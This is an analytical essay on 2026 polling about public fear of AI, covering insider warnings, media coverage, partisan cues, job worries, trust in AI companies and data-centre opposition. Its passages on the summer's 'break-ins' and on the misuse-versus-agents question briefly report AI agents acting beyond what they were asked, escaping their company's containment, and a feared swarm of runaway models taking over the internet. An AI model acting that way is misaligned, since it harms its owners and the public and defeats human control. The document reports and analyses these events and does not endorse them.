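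A second possibility is that people listened to insiders. In Britain, almost one in four adults, and about a third of those aged 18 to 34, said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Priya Minhas of Opinium, which carried out the poll, said the wider conversation was "cutting through" and affecting behaviour as well as attitudes. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported rising worry in the same month.

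The Opinium result relies on people's own accounts of why they acted, and people are poor judges of that. Someone who had lost interest in a chatbot might give the warnings as a more respectable reason, and nobody checked how much these people had used AI before. The timing does support the idea that the insiders had an effect, since their warnings were fresh when British worry rose. In the small AI Impacts polls of 2024, the argument that experts were worried was the least persuasive one, but those participants read a sentence about anonymous experts, whereas in 2026 a named person gave up a job.

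Alternatively, the amount of coverage may have mattered more than its content. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Heavy coverage can make a danger seem important by repetition alone. But half the respondents in the same poll were unsure whether AI was good or bad for society or did not answer, while 39% said it was bad and 11% said it was good. The theory of collective symbolic coping predicts that the undecided group should shrink as coverage grows. Half is a large share after weeks of front-page news, but without earlier figures, it is impossible to tell whether the share was previously higher.

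The last explanation is that people took cues from their party. Trump has strongly supported AI and the construction of data centres, which gave Democrats a reason to dislike them and Republicans a reason to approve. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found a partisan reversal in a survey of 5,154 adults in July and early August. Since late 2024, confidence in AI had fallen from 56% to 44% among Democrats and risen from 45% to 56% among Republicans, while the national figure had hardly changed.

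Party cues can explain why liberals and conservatives moved apart, and the Rutgers survey shows that the split began well before the September warnings. But they do not explain the overall level of fear well. Canadians, Britons and the French were about as likely as Americans to see a serious risk, although they had neither Republicans nor Democrats to follow. The cues on the American right were also mixed, since Trump wanted rapid development and Bannon wanted the government to act. A third of Republicans told Reuters/Ipsos that the administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough or at all, and 61% wanted stricter regulation.

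The effects of the break-ins, the warnings and the coverage are almost impossible to separate, because all three came within weeks of each other and each strengthened the others. The public needed somebody who understood the systems to explain what a break-in had to do with extinction, and the insiders' argument was easier to believe when it could start from something that had already happened. Neither would have reached most people without heavy coverage. Together, the three probably made an existing worry more urgent and tied it to a political demand for a slowdown, which 55% of Americans called a good thing and 13% a bad one.

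None of the four explains the increase before March 2026, the clearest change in the repeated questions about harm. Fear of job losses is a better candidate. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). CBS News found in September that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. This is only a correlation, and a general dislike of AI could produce both answers. But people who already think AI threatens their livelihood have less reason to dismiss warnings that it could kill them.

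### People using AI, or AI acting alone

In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans said they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen, and 12% gave no opinion. CBS News asked about each concern separately and found the same order, so the order is not just a result of Quinnipiac making people choose.

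The result is surprising because the summer's news was about agents doing things nobody had asked for. If the break-ins had replaced people's earlier idea of the danger, more of them would probably have chosen the agents. However, Quinnipiac published no earlier figure for this question, so the share may have been far below 33% a year before.

Misuse is easier to picture because people already know about fraudsters, hackers and hostile governments, and AI only gives them a better tool. To fear an autonomous agent, people have to imagine a machine with an aim of its own, and the best-known image of that still comes from the *Terminator* films. In September, King Charles spoke of the "existential dangers" of AI falling into the wrong hands, applying the experts' word for the worst outcome to misuse.

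The break-ins could fit either answer. A company built the agents, set them a task and failed to contain them. Someone who blames the company might say humans did the harm, even though no human chose it. Quinnipiac's wording left no obvious place for negligence, though many people would describe an accident at a chemical plant that way.

The public's emphasis on misuse is consistent with surveys of experts. When University College London asked AI researchers what worried them most, they named malicious use more often than problems of control, and German academics thought misuse by criminals far more likely than loss of control. Misuse is already happening, so it makes sense to put it first. But the two dangers call for different precautions. Keeping AI away from criminals and hostile states would not stop a respectable company's system from acting against its owner's wishes.

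Amodei described a disaster bigger than the hacking of one company but short of the end of the world. According to Kommersant, he feared that within six to twelve months a "swarm" of runaway models could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most people have had a day without a working connection, so they can imagine a longer and more widespread failure. This scenario may help people understand loss of control better than the film robot does, because it begins with software and doesn't require the AI to be hateful or conscious. No poll has shown whether the public has taken up the image.

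### Confession or advertising?

These warnings came from an industry that most Americans did not trust. In the Quinnipiac poll, 45% of respondents had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had not much, 21% had some and 3% had a lot.

Many Americans distrusted the leaders of AI companies and also feared what the companies were building. In the same poll, 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders. Since the two figures add up to 147%, at least 47% of respondents must have given both answers.

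People who see the warnings as advertising can argue that a company that says its product could destroy humanity is also saying that the product is very powerful. Some critics called the 2023 extinction statement a marketing ploy for this reason, and Landymore wrote in 2026 that most Americans were "buying" the claim. A slowdown could also help the leading companies by making it harder for weaker rivals to catch up. Kommersant notes that an agreement between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to slow down might look like collusion and break American competition law.

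Others would treat the warnings as a confession. Courts and the public tend to believe statements that hurt the person who makes them, and it is hard to see how a company gains customers by saying its work might kill them. Altman's decision not to list OpenAI's shares in 2026 was a real sacrifice if safety was the true reason. The researcher who resigned gave up a job, which makes him a more convincing witness than an executive who issues a warning and carries on as before.

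The public's demands fit the idea of a confession better. Most people accepted that there was a danger, thought the companies had done too little about it and wanted somebody independent to check their work. A company that appears to admit a danger can persuade even people who distrust it, but the apparent admission may be a poor guide to the danger, as it was when British supermarkets withdrew GM foods in the 1990s.

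These polls cannot establish how people judged the warnings, because the pollsters did not ask about the companies' motives for giving them. In May, CBS News did ask why AI companies were encouraging people to use AI, and the answers ranged from making everyday tasks easier to replacing human workers altogether. Pollsters could give random groups the same warning from a chief executive, an employee who had resigned and a university scientist, then compare how many in each group believed it. They would need to ask separately about employees, since Quinnipiac's question covered only the leaders.

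People who distrusted the companies had little faith in the government either. The AP-NORC poll found that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% of voters said the Trump administration was not taking the risks seriously enough, and 54% said the same of Congress. Stephanie Stewart, a 53-year-old science teacher in Sunset, Utah, told the Associated Press that "there is no handling of the issue". She still wanted the companies regulated, so her distrust had not turned into the resignation that researchers found among people in earthquake zones.

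### Data centres: a symbol of the danger or a separate complaint?

A data centre is a huge, sometimes noisy building full of computers that uses a great deal of electricity and often water. If people need a concrete object for an abstract worry, as the theory of social representations holds, opposition to data centres might be the form that fear of AI takes in local politics.

Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* disagrees, calling the fear of extinction and the opposition to data centres "two distinct channels of opposition" to the same thing. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides the best test. It surveyed a panel of American adults in February and March and again in June and July. Each round had about 1,300 respondents, and 1,241 people took part in both, so a different mix of respondents cannot explain the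 changes.

People do not seem to see data centres as a stand-in for AI. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% in four months, while the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Among Republicans, opposition rose from 39% to 54%, although they were no more pessimistic about AI than before.

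The same people should also hold both views, but the comparison between users and non-users of AI suggests that often they do not.

| June–July 2026 | Never used AI in the past month | Used AI many times or almost every day |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI's impact on the country to be negative | 54% | 29% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 64% | 60% |

Heavy users were much more hopeful about AI than non-users, but almost as opposed to having a data centre nearby. They probably object to living near one rather than to AI itself, much as people who fly often may not want to live beside an airport.

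People also give local and practical reasons that don't require an opinion about superintelligence. In an Associated Press poll published in September, about 60% of people, whatever their party, supported limits on new data centres, and people shared concerns about local water supplies and electricity prices, according to Common Dreams.

Opposition to data centres and pessimism about AI do overlap in some groups. Young adults were more likely than people over 65 both to oppose data centres (70% versus 57%) and to expect a negative impact from AI (47% versus 30%). More importantly, Annenberg's interviews ended on 19 July, before the warnings of September and most of the disclosures about break-ins. By the autumn, people who had disliked data centres for their noise in the spring could have come to associate them with wider worries about AI. Annenberg could test this by interviewing the same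 people again and checking whether those who had become more worried about AI had also turned against data centres.

For now, data centres look like a separate grievance that gives people who fear AI some allies. They are in one way a better image of AI than the Terminator, because AI models do run in them. But they draw attention to where the machines are rather than to what the systems on them might do. A town that blocks a data centre will avoid the noise and may have cheaper electricity, but the company can run the same model somewhere else.
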